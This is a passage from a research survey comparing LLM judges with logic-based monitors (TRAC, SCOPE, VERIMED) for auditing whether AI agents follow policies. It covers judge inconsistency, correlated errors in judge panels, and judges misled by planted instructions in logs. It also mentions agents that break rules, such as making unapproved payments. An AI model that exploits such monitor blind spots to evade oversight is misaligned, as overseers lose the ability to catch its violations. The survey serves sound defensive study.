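The lowest figure, from *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, is low partly because the two people who labelled each run agreed with each other only 80.0% of the time. When they disagreed, the judge could match only one of them, so it could not have scored above 90%. On the 128 runs where they agreed, the judge gave the same verdict 85.2% of the time. *LPS-Bench* counted only runs on which its two annotators agreed, so its 96.2% is more fairly compared with this 85.2%.

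The remaining gap may come from the questions the judges were asked, since it's easier to apply a criterion written for one test case, as in *LPS-Bench*, than to decide whether an agent overstepped its authority. An auditor in a company will often have less information than either judge had. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) points out that a judge in ordinary use has no correct run to compare with and must work out what the agent should have done from the request and the tool descriptions.

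Evidence from 2025 was encouraging but came from small samples. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with human judges on at most two of 40 cases for each agent model.

Overall agreement with human labels can hide a judge's weaknesses on particular questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as judges against human labels on 200 runs of coding agents. The models did well on questions about file reading and the use of computing resources, but worse on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

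*Time to REFLECT* (2026) is more damaging to the case for judges. It planted single flaws in research agents' work and tested whether judges noticed them. The best overall scores were 45.7% for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for the final report. Several leading models detected errors in the structure of a tool call fairly easily, but had much more trouble with claims that lacked support or misrepresented the evidence. Misleading summaries contain such claims, so judges may be weakest at detecting some of the harms that make a reader necessary.

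### Rewording the policy

A judge should change its verdicts when a policy's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both requirements. They took 500 agent runs from two benchmarks, had a model rewrite a safety policy, and kept only rewrites that three annotators certified as equivalent. GPT-5.4 mini judged all 500 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol each judged between 200 and 245.

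Since a judge may change its verdict even when nobody touches the prompt, the team measured the excess:

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change when the same prompt runs again

Across all equivalent rewrites, the excess was 1.1% for GPT-5.4 mini, about 3.5% for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, and 7.6% for Gemini. Moving the exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front had the largest effect on DeepSeek, where the excess was 9.1%. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request, but a judge labeled the run unsafe every time. After the exceptions were moved to the front, it labeled the run safe, although no exception applied. The new verdict was correct, but the run and the policy's meaning had not changed.

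The judges responded much more strongly to a change in meaning than to a change in wording. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, and only one of the 516 changes went in the wrong direction. This is good evidence that judges follow a changed policy immediately. Weng and colleagues describe the reactions to meaning and wording as comparable in strength, but their figures don't support that.

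GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than between identical runs. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, because 31% of its changed verdicts concerned clear cases under equivalent rewrites, but ordinary variation could account for those changes. The main experiment also used one standard policy, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may not hold for a policy with hundreds of clauses.

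### Panels of judges

Developers often ask several models and take the majority verdict, hoping that different models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets on text inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

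Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated and took the average, φ. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes for a panel of k judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If the judges' errors were unrelated, φ would be 0 and the nine judges would count as nine independent ones. On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so they counted as only 2.18 independent judges, and adding any number of similar judges would keep the total below 2.6. The panel answered 72.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them.

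These were short questions about language, and people disagreed about many of the answers, so the figures may not hold for agent transcripts. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel counted as only 2.67 votes. A panel may help more with sensitivity to wording. Weng and colleagues found that rewording the policy changed each model's verdicts on a largely different set of runs, so a majority vote should cancel some of that error.

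The same reasoning applies to a judge and the agent it audits. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that an auditor from the agent's own model family tends to miss what the agent missed, and that adding more auditors from that family can't fix this. The paper recommends an auditor that shares as few components with the agent as possible. Using a judge from another company may not be enough, since the most closely correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A logic solver shares no trained model with the agent, which counts in favour of symbolic checks.

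### Objections from the symbolic side

Xiao and colleagues designed their checker to give the same verdict on the same trace every time. Model judges can give different verdicts on the same input, even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove random choice from the output. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, and its verdicts differed on ten of the prompts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found that rerunning GPT-4.1 unchanged altered the outcome on 21.2% of 500 prompts. Judges of agent runs seem steadier, as two runs of the judge in *SkillForgeBench* differed on 3.3% of decisions.

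People who use language models as judges reply that overall scores barely change and that repetition helps. The total in Yorke's experiment shifted by about one point. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote over 11 runs was enough, on average, to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability. These results answer the objection for a team that compares two agents and, at the expense of extra runs, for a company that disputes a single finding. But repetition makes a verdict stable without making it correct. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge of τ²-bench runs repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark's scoring may be wrong in some of the disagreements. The same paper cites a review of 1,302 web-agent runs in which rule-based scoring under-reported the agents' success.

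Another objection is that the reasons a judge gives may not be what caused its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached irrelevant labels to answers, then swapped the labels without changing the text. The judges favoured answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950, and answers attributed to a person over those attributed to a model, but their explanations did not mention the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found that judges rarely acknowledged such cues. Feng and colleagues accept the point and do not treat their guard's explanations as a verified account of how it reached a verdict.

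Hoover and colleagues value explanations for their practical use. When they gave DynaGuard's explanations to a small model that had broken its instructions, the model's accuracy on a test of instruction-following rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. A reviewer can also check a stated reason against the log, whatever produced it. This works well when a judge raises an alarm, but when it passes a run, it may not point to any particular step, and the reviewer has to read the whole log to find what it missed.

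The judge also reads text that the audited agent wrote or copied from elsewhere. A planted instruction that misled the agent may mislead the judge too. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an agent's own account their lowest grade as evidence. Developers of judges therefore separate the policy from the record. Feng and colleagues put the policy in their guard's trusted instructions and the record in a marked region, where any instructions count only as evidence. This protection depends on the guard keeping the two apart. A rule engine never interprets text in the record as a command, but it can still accept a false record, as Agent-C does when the agent records a consent that the customer never gave.

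### What each side concedes

Researchers who use judges leave exact checks to programs. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses programs for violations that show up in tool arguments, results or changes of state, and a model judge where someone must interpret the request or the content. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), GPT-4o judges 250 tasks. In another 50, an attack succeeds if the agent clicks on a planted pop-up, so a program checks the coordinates of the click. Hoover and colleagues list counting among the ways a guard can fail, and give the example of a rule to connect users to a human once they have said "representative" four times, but not before. A program can check this rule with a counter. It can also compare the order of two events however far apart they are, whereas judges lose accuracy over long gaps.

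Researchers who work on symbolic methods concede that auditing needs something that can read text, mostly by using language models in their own work. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules on agents at the operating-system level, but one of its tests uses a language model to judge whether it intervened correctly. VIGIL and MENTOR also depend on language models to interpret written rules or free text.

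## The case for letting models label events and logic judge them

If programs are better at counting and ordering events, and models are better at reading, an auditor can give each the part it does well. Alamdari and colleagues built their auditing software, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), around this division. At each step of a run, a language model answers small questions about what just happened, such as whether a manager approved invoice B, without seeing the rule being audited. A program then works out from these answers alone whether the run still complies with the rule.

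### Rewriting the rule after each step

Like Xiao and colleagues' checker, TRAC rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. Logicians call this technique progression. It needs only a few rules, in which p is a predicate and f and g are formulas:

```
prg(p)            = true if p holds at this step, otherwise false
prg(next f)       = f
prg(always f)     = prg(f) and (always f)
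prg(eventually f) = prg(f) or (eventually f)
prg(f until g)    = prg(g) or (prg(f) and (f until g))
```

For instance, the program splits "always f" into a requirement that f hold at the present step and a requirement that f hold at all later steps. It keeps "and", "or" and "not" in place and rewrites the formulas inside them.

These rules look forward in time, whereas the payments rule in its earlier form looks back to an approval "once before". But the payments rule has an equivalent that looks forward: the agent makes no large transfer for invoice x until a human approves x, and if nobody ever approves x, it never makes one. Let R(x) stand for this formula, and let large(x) mean that the agent sends more than $10,000 for x. Progression then gives:

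prg(R(x)) = approved(x) or (not large(x) and R(x))

The program replaces approved(x) and large(x) with true or false, according to the labels for the current step, and simplifies the result. TRAC's logic has no variables, so the company needs a copy of the formula for each invoice. The company can add these copies as invoices arrive, because TRAC accepts new formulas during a run.

| Step | Labels | What remains of the rule |
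|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (invoices A and B arrive) | R(A) and R(B) |
| 2 | transfer(A) | R(A) and R(B) |
| 3 | approved(B) | R(A) |
| 4 | transfer(B), large(B) | R(A) |
| 5 | none (invoice C arrives) | R(A) and R(C) |
| 6 | transfer(C), large(C) | false |

At step 3, approved(B) is true, so R(B) becomes true and is dropped. At step 6, approved(C) is false and large(C) is true, so R(C) becomes "false or (false and R(C))". This simplifies to false, so TRAC reports a violation.

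Most runtime monitors compile their formulas into an automaton, a fixed diagram of states. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because the remaining formula stays readable, so TRAC can report which rule was broken or paste the unmet part of a rule into the agent's prompt. TRAC also records each step at which the formula changed, along with the text and labels, so a reviewer of the payments run could go straight to steps 3 and 6.

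Once a formula becomes false, it stays false, so basic TRAC wouldn't detect a second unapproved transfer for C. A variant restarts the formula after each violation, which lets an auditor count violations. But it also restarts the formula after each "satisfied" verdict, which can cause false alarms. If R(B) restarted after the approval at step 3, the transfer at step 4 would look unapproved. The company could avoid this by defining the predicate as "a human has approved B by now", which stays true after step 3, but then the labeller has to track past approvals.

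### What the theorem guarantees

Alamdari and colleagues' soundness proof guarantees that TRAC's "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are correct if the labeller is perfect, but it doesn't cover "undecided". For example, one rule might oblige the agent to pay invoice C eventually while another forbids any payment for C. No run can satisfy both, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But progression rewrites each rule separately, so TRAC reports "undecided" until the agent pays. Alamdari and colleagues cite Bauer and Falcone's argument that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. A solver could also find this contradiction before the run begins, but meeting the proof's assumption of a perfect labeller is much harder.

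### The auditing experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with model judges on logs from three text environments. In a truck puzzle from a planning competition, the agent delivers 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. In TextWorld, a text game, it cooks a meal under four rules, such as examining each item right after taking it. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school experiments, it measures a temperature under five rules, such as going through any door it has just opened. The agents were given the rules but sometimes broke them.

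Four auditing methods received the same logs. One judge had only the log and the rules in English. Another also had one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule. A third had the examples and a list of the predicates that were actually true at each step. The fourth was TRAC with a language model as its labeller. The researchers scored each method by F1 over 40 runs. As the reference, they treated TRAC's results as correct when a program read the exact labels from the environment's state.

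TRAC scored highest in all three environments, and even small labelling models combined with TRAC beat the largest models acting as judges. The most informative result is that giving a judge the true predicates didn't reliably improve its score. Those judges no longer had to work out what had happened at each step, but they still failed to work out which rules the sequence broke.

The comparison nevertheless favours TRAC in some ways. The judge had to check every action against every rule in a single answer, which in the truck puzzle meant 27 rules at once, while the labeller's prompt covered only one action. Models are more accurate on single rules, so a judge that checked the rules one at a time might have done better.

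The scoring also follows TRAC's own conventions. If an agent loads a package three times under the rule "load at most once", the second load breaks the rule and, on an ordinary reading, so does the third. TRAC restarts the formula after the second load and counts the third as a first load, so a judge that flags the third is scored as raising a false alarm. Such cases may be rare, but part of a judge's measured error can come from counting violations differently than TRAC does.

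The labellers were very accurate in two of the environments. In ScienceWorld, all six that the researchers measured got 98% or 99% of labels right. In TextWorld, five of them did, and the smallest, Qwen 2.5 7B, got 87%. In the truck puzzle, all six scored between 77% and 79%. Model size made almost no difference there, so the lower accuracy is probably due to the task. Some of the truck rules depend on whether an area of the truck is free, which depends on earlier loads and can't be seen in a single action.

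### Longer gaps and more rules

To find out why judges fail, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial traces in which labelling is trivial. A typical step mentions a red oval, the number 19 and a deer. The judge had to decide whether the complete trace satisfied a formula, and half of the traces did. The simple formula required event A and, at some later step, event B. The complex formula was a tree of 16 alternative sequences that all ended in the same event. Each setting had 40 samples across ten random seeds.

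- **Distance between events:** The researchers varied the gap between A and B from 1 to 1,000 steps. With the simple formula, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 and fell almost to guessing, while the strongest models remained accurate. With the complex formula, the strongest models also declined as the gaps grew.
- **Number of rules:** The judges checked between 1 and 20 rules on the same trace. Accuracy fell as rules were added, for smaller models even with simple rules and for the strongest models with complex ones.
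- **Amount of detail:** Each step described several numbered objects, and the rule concerned only some of them. The additional detail misled smaller models with both formulas, but the strongest models only with the complex one.

The researchers also tried stating the rules in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula attached. None of these reliably helped across models and rules. They didn't run TRAC on these traces because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct.

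The results support using logic for long traces with many intricate rules. They are weaker evidence for using it when a company's rules resemble the simple formula, which the strongest models handled well even at long distances. The payments rule is about as complex as that formula. The judges also had no tools, and the prompt told them to answer "valid" or "invalid". A judge that can write and run a short script might avoid the problem, and Alamdari and colleagues name monitors written by language models as future work.

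The models in the paper are also old by now. Developers released GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Newer models may stay accurate over longer gaps and more complicated rules, so the point at which a judge fails in these tests is weak evidence of where a current one would fail.

### Acting before a violation

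Another version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. It has a model write several possible continuations of the run, labels them and rewrites the formula through each one. The estimated risk is the share of continuations that contain a violation. For example, after the payments agent reads invoice C at step 5, four out of five continuations might include an unapproved transfer, which gives an estimated risk of 80%.

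When the risk exceeds a threshold, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways. It can generate five candidate steps and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, add the unmet rule to the agent's prompt as a warning, or take the next step from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules. Alamdari and colleagues tested these interventions in the same three environments, looking three steps ahead. For every pairing of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance.

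The researchers deliberately chose models weak enough that violations would not be rare, so the benefit may be smaller for the best models. The continuations also contain no new input from outside, so TRAC can predict that the agent will skip the approval request, but not how a manager would answer one.

### How label errors add up

If a labeller gets each step wrong with probability e, and its errors are independent, the probability that it labels a run of n steps without any error is:

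(1 − e)^n

A labeller that gets 1% of steps wrong will label a 200-step run without error only 13% of the time. With an error rate of 0.1%, that rises to 82%. To reach 95%, the labeller could make only about one error in 3,900 steps.

Many labelling errors don't matter. In the truck puzzle, a labeller with 78% accuracy would have only an 8% chance of getting ten labels in a row right, yet TRAC still beat the judges. In the payments run, a wrong label about the approval of A changes nothing, because A costs only $4,000. Errors about B's approval are also harmless once R(B) has dropped out at step 3.

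Whether an error changes the verdict depends on the form of the rule:

| Rule | Predicate wrongly labelled true | True predicate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Never p | False alarm | Violation missed, unless the labeller catches p at another step |
| Eventually p | An unmet duty looks complete | A completed duty looks unmet, unless p happens again |
| No p before q | Wrong p: false alarm if q hasn't happened. Wrong q: a later violation goes unnoticed | Missed p: violation missed. Missed q: false alarm if p follows |

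Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to give legal advice, and the labeller wrongly detects legal advice in 1% of harmless messages. In a harmless run of 200 messages, it has an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Under the payments rule, labelling errors can instead hide a violation, because a single false approval makes R(C) true permanently. If the agent and the manager exchange 20 messages about invoice C without an approval, and the labeller mistakes each of them for an approval with probability 1%, TRAC has an 18% chance of missing the unapproved transfer.

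These figures assume independent errors, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it reads one manager's "noted" as an approval, it will probably do so every time. More runs are then error-free than the formula predicts, but the errors are concentrated in that manager's runs, and asking the same model again doesn't remove them.

A company can ask a model for fewer labels. Code can read the amount of a transfer, as long as the log records tool calls correctly. The remaining formula also shows which predicates still matter, so after step 3 nobody needs to ask whether a message approves B.

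### Predicates with no sharp edge

People sometimes can't agree on what counts as an error. If a rule requires a warm greeting, one reader may find "Hello, what's your account number?" warm enough while another finds it curt. If a health company forbids its chatbot to give medical advice, "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen" clearly counts as advice and the clinic's opening hours clearly don't, but people will disagree about "Many patients find that ibuprofen helps". The theorem requires a labeller that never assigns an incorrect predicate, but "incorrect" has no clear meaning for a sentence like this.

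The company can write its own definition of medical advice, such as any message that names a drug and a dose. This makes labelling easy, but it leaves out a message that tells a patient to stop taking a drug. The company has then fallen into the formalism trap in defining a single predicate, before anyone has written a formula.

Auditors can also have several people label a sample of messages and measure how often they agree. If they agree only 80% of the time, as in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, a labelling accuracy of 99% can only mean that the model agrees with one person or definition. Logic can't resolve the disagreement, but it can show which predicate people disagree about.

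### Labels that depend on earlier turns

The manager may approve invoice C by writing "Yes, that one too". A labeller that sees only this message can't tell which invoice the manager means. Alamdari and colleagues allow for this by letting the labelling function use the whole history up to the current step. But the labeller then has to connect events that may be far apart, and judges did this badly in the synthetic tests.

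Splitting the predicate can help. If the manager writes "fine, but check the account number first", the labeller can record a conditional approval at that step and the completed check at a later one. The formula then requires both before the transfer. The labeller only has to interpret one message or action at a time, and the program connects them. This works if somebody has already defined predicates for conditional approvals. A manager can attach any condition to an approval, so some messages will fit none of the predicates.

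### Carrying doubt forward

A labeller that must answer yes or no has to guess when it is unsure, and some of its guesses will be wrong. It could answer "unknown" instead, and the program could work with three values, true, false and unknown. "p or q" is true if either part is true, even if the other is unknown, and "p and q" is false if either part is false.

Suppose the labeller can't tell whether the message at step 3 approved B, and let u stand for the claim that it did. After step 3, the rule for B reduces to "u or R(B)". If the manager clearly approves B before the transfer, this formula becomes true whether or not u is true. If the agent makes the large transfer first, R(B) becomes false and only u remains. Whether the agent broke the rule then depends only on the message at step 3, which a person can read.

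This doubt can remain after the log has closed, unlike the verdict "undecided", which reflects an unknown future. If the labeller answers "unknown" too often, a reviewer ends up reading most of the log.

#### Leaving questions for a human

Garg, Jia and Datta developed this method for auditing health records in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, long before language models could label text. Their logic separates objective predicates, which a program can check, from subjective ones, which need a person. For example, US privacy law allows a hospital to send information to the police if it believes that a death was suspicious, and whether the hospital believes this is a subjective predicate. Their algorithm, reduce, checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the remaining part as a formula.

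One of their examples is a policy on patients who ask for their own records. The records department must answer as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at the latest. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. When the algorithm first runs, the log contains her request but no answer, so the leftover formula requires one by day 33. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends her a message. The algorithm runs again on the longer log, confirms Bob's role and the date, and leaves three questions:

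- Does Bob's message contain Alice's medical record?
- Was it infeasible to answer her on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to answer her on day 7?

The algorithm generates questions about days 3 and 7 because the log records no other times before Bob's answer. If a person says yes to all three questions, the hospital has met its duty towards Alice. If not, another answer before day 33 could still meet that duty, provided that answering any earlier was infeasible.

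Garg and colleagues prove that the leftover formula is equivalent to the original policy, however the log grows. They also prove that it contains only statements whose truth the log doesn't determine, so nobody has to judge a statement that the log already determines. Both results assume that a statement's truth value never changes once the log has determined it. A model's labels don't automatically meet this condition, because a later message can show that an earlier label was wrong.

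The algorithm must also handle rules about all messages, of which there are infinitely many. Garg and colleagues restrict each such rule to cases a program can list from the log, such as the messages the hospital sent. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, by Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, describes a trade-off between this kind of audit and online monitoring. Monitors that store intermediate results save time and memory, but those available at the time couldn't handle a policy if infinitely many cases could satisfy part of it.

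The amount of work left for people depends on the policy. Garg and colleagues examined the 84 disclosure clauses in the privacy rule of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. They estimated that their algorithm could settle every statement in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. In the other 43, people would have to settle more than a fifth of the statements. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) reports that in tests on simulated logs, the algorithm was fast enough for practical use.

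A language model could now answer some of the questions that this method leaves to people. It could probably recognise a medical record in Bob's message. But whether the department could have answered on day 7 depends on its workload, which the message may not mention.

#### Using probabilities

A labeller could also give a probability for each predicate. Suppose two messages might have approved invoice C before the transfer, and the labeller gives them probabilities of 70% and 50%. The agent broke the rule if neither was an approval. If the two possibilities are independent, the probability of a violation is:

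(1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15

The auditor could then read the runs with the highest probabilities first. But the two messages come from the same manager and concern the same invoice, so independence is doubtful. Without assuming independence, the probability could be anywhere between 0 and 30%.

The labeller's probabilities must also be calibrated. If it gives a set of messages a 70% probability of being approvals, about 70% of them should be approvals. For a vague predicate, it isn't clear what the probability measures. A 60% probability that a greeting is warm could mean that 60% of readers would call it warm. More evidence wouldn't settle whether the greeting is warm, so it would be a mistake to treat the probability as doubt about a hidden fact.

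### Compiling a policy into small questions

In TRAC, a person or a program has to supply the predicates and the formula. In *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), strong language models turn a written policy into a program. The program sends narrow questions to a small model, uses code for exact operations such as counting words, and combines the results in ordinary Python.

For example, one policy governs a critic that checks messages from a fitness coach. The resulting program asks a small model five questions about the message and uses code to count the message's words and sentences. It then checks whether the critic's verdict and reasons match those results.

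Mazza and Levi prefer Python to the more restricted forms used in earlier systems, such as checklists, weighted rules or probability calculations over predicates. They argue that these forms can't choose the next question based on an earlier answer or repeat a check on parts of the text selected during the run. However, using Python means giving up TRAC's guarantee. Their method checks the program against a strong model's reading of the policy, and they acknowledge that verifying such programs is still an open problem.

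The search starts with the whole policy as a single question. Claude Opus 4.8 examines the program's mistakes and rewrites or splits the questions. It also generates new cases where the program may depart from the policy. A case enters the training set only if a separate reading of the policy gives it the intended label. The search runs for up to eight rounds. A small model answers the questions throughout, so the search favours questions that a small model can handle.

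Mazza and Levi tested the programs on four tasks. Coaching is the fitness example. In Escalation, a support agent should hand a customer to a human after the customer raises the same unresolved problem three times, and the program must decide whether the agent did so exactly then. In Plan, the program checks a short research plan within a very long agent trace. In Tile-match, it identifies which tiles on a financial dashboard a user means. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in Tile-match, where they measure overlap with the correct set of tiles.

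| Model and method | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, whole policy in prompt | 60 | 56 | 59 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE program | 85 | 82 | 87 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, SCOPE program | 78 | 91 | 86 | 89 |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, whole policy | 94 | 89 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning, whole policy | 96 | 78 | 89 | 83 |

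Splitting the policy helped GPT-5.4 nano on every task. With the same model, AFlow, a system that searches for chains of model calls, scored 86% on Escalation, better than SCOPE, but did worse than SCOPE on the other tasks. Stronger models gained less from splitting. On Coaching, the search with Gemini 3.5 Flash ended with a single question, so the best program it found was a reworded policy. Splitting therefore seems most useful when a company can't afford a strong model for every check.

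Running the programs on an inexpensive model cost 9 to 47 times less than giving the whole policy to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the verdicts were more stable. Over five runs of Tile-match, the verdict changed at least once on 5% to 7% of the samples when DeepSeek or a Qwen3 model ran the program, compared with 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37% for GPT-5.5 when they were given the whole policy.

The test sets are small, with 71 to 286 samples. DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by three points on Plan, a difference of only two or three cases. The gap on Coaching is about 11 cases, so it is less likely to be chance. Escalation is the best test of labels that depend on earlier turns, because the program has to recognise a problem when it is repeated in different words. DeepSeek's 91% there shows that decomposition can work for such labels, though an error rate of one dialogue in eleven is still too high for a guardrail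 that blocks payments.

SCOPE's results also can't show how accurately the small model answers each question, because the training data and the tests label only the final verdict. Two wrong answers can cancel out and produce a correct verdict. The record of each answer lets a reviewer find the question that led to a verdict, but the reviewer still has to check whether the small model answered it correctly.

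### Measuring the labeller

Researchers could settle much of this by measuring how often labellers err on each predicate in real deployments. An average over all predicates isn't enough. The six-step payments run has 18 labels for whether a human approved A, B or C at each step, and only one is true. A labeller that always answers "no" gets 17 of the 18 right, or 94%, but never recognises an approval.

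A useful test would report false approvals and missed approvals separately, and whether errors cluster around particular people or phrases. It would use real messages, each labelled by at least two people, and texts written to mislead the model, such as a supplier's claim that management has already approved the invoice.

Showing that a labeller rarely makes errors requires a large sample. If a reviewer checks 300 random labels and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the labeller makes fewer than one error in 3,900 steps, the reviewer would need to check about 12,000 labels and find no errors.

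Known error rates are useful even when they are too high to trust the verdict on a single run. An auditor can use them to correct an estimate over many runs:

true share of violations = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

If TRAC flags 5% of runs, raises false alarms on 2% of harmless runs and misses 10% of violations, then about 3.4% of runs contain a violation. The error rates in this formula apply to whole runs, so the auditor has to measure them on complete runs or calculate them from the label errors and the form of the rule.

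The same logs should also go to a current model judge that checks one rule at a time and can run code. Alamdari and colleagues' judges had neither advantage, so their results can't show how much of TRAC's lead would remain against such a judge.

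## Whether a written rule can be turned into a formula that means the same

A perfect labeller is no use to a company whose formula doesn't match its policy. The one-sentence payments policy forbids transfers above $10,000 without human approval, and it can reasonably be translated into at least three different formulas.

### One sentence, three formulas

On the loosest reading, the agent may send any large transfer once a human has approved something. On a stricter reading, the human must have approved that particular payment, as in the formula from the six-step run. On the strictest, the threshold applies to everything the agent sends to one payee in a day, so splitting a payment doesn't get around it. In symbols, total(x) stands for the day's transfers to the payee of x, including x itself:

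```
any approval:       G ∀x ( transfer(x) ∧ amount(x) > 10,000 → O ∃y approved(y) )
matching approval:  G ∀x ( transfer(x) ∧ amount(x) > 10,000 → O approved(x) )
daily total:        G ∀x ( transfer(x) ∧ total(x) > 10,000  → O approved(x) )
```

Here is one day on which the three formulas disagree.

| Step | What the trace records | Any approval | Matching approval | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
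| 1 | A manager approves invoice B from supplier North | – | – | – |
| 2 | The agent sends North $18,000 for B | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 3 | The agent sends South $12,500 for C | allowed | breach | breach |
| 4 | The agent sends East $6,000 for D | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 5 | The agent sends East $6,000 for E | allowed | allowed | breach |

Any transfer that breaks one of these formulas also breaks the stricter ones. If the company wanted the daily-total formula but got the matching-approval one, its audits would report no violations while split payments went through, so they would not reveal the mistake.

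The matching formula has another gap. If x stands for an invoice and the agent pays B twice, the single approval is enough for both transfers. The finance department would presumably object, but the English sentence doesn't cover this case.

### How a language model writes the formula

In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) describe VERIMED, a system that translates requirements for medical devices into logic. Their main test uses 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Autoformalisation of this kind has four steps:

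1. **Choose the variables.** VERIMED uses 85, each with a type. For example, "bolus_active" is true or false, and "volume" is a number.
2. **Write the rules.** A language model turns each sentence into a condition and a consequence. "If bolus is active and infused volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm shall activate" becomes `(=> (and bolus_active (> volume 400.0)) alarm_active)`.
3. **Translate the text under examination.** A model expresses a question and a proposed answer in the same variables.
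4. **Solve.** An SMT solver looks for a situation in which every rule holds and the answer is false. If there is none, the answer follows from the rules.

The choice of variables determines much of what a rule can mean. If the payments policy has one number called "amount" and one true-or-false variable called "approved", nobody can write the matching rule, because an approval of B and an approval of C both just set "approved" to true. VERIMED's variables also describe only the present state of the machine, so, as Hall and Eiers acknowledge, a requirement such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" loses its reference to time. The word "before" in a payments rule would be lost in the same way.

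Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, give an example from access control. A musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. One vocabulary gives each user a role, such as "band member". Another links each album to a band and each band to its members. With the first vocabulary, a member of any band could download the album. The team points out that no later check can reveal this mistake, so someone has to notice it while reviewing the vocabulary.

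### Failures that raise no error

Syntax errors do little harm because the solver rejects the formula. Mistakes in formulas that it accepts are more harmful. A rule may have a condition that can never be met, for instance because the model wrote the threshold in cents and the bank caps transfers at a lower amount. The rules may also contradict each other. Then no situation satisfies all of them, so the solver never finds a counterexample and every answer seems to follow from the policy.

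VERIMED runs four queries to find structural defects:

- **Consistency:** can all the rules hold together?
- **Vacuousness:** can the rule's condition never arise?
- **Violatability:** could anything break the rule?
- **Redundancy:** do the other rules already guarantee it?

These queries can miss a contradiction that arises only in some cases. Suppose one manual requires the agent to send large transfers on the day the invoice arrives and another requires it to wait until the next day. Both rules hold on any day without a large transfer, so the set is consistent. Each rule can trigger, each can be broken, and neither makes the other redundant. But once a large invoice arrives, the agent can't follow both rules, and the solver will accept any answer about what the agent should do.

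The queries found two redundant rules in the haemodialysis requirements, but no contradictions and no rules that could never trigger. One of the redundant rules requires an alarm when the pressure in a vein falls below a limit. The solver classified it as redundant because another rule requires the pressure to always stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. An engineer who therefore deleted the alarm would remove the protection for when the pressure drops anyway. For this reason, Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a reason to examine a rule, not as proof that the rule is unnecessary.

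A rule with the wrong meaning is harder to find than any of these defects. Hall and Eiers introduced a fault into each of the 64 requirements in turn, such as a changed threshold or a reversed action. All 64 faulty sets remained consistent, including one that reversed what the machine must do when the dialysis fluid is too cold. Comparing each faulty formula with the original exposed 63 of the faults, but a company translating its policy for the first time has no original formula to compare with.

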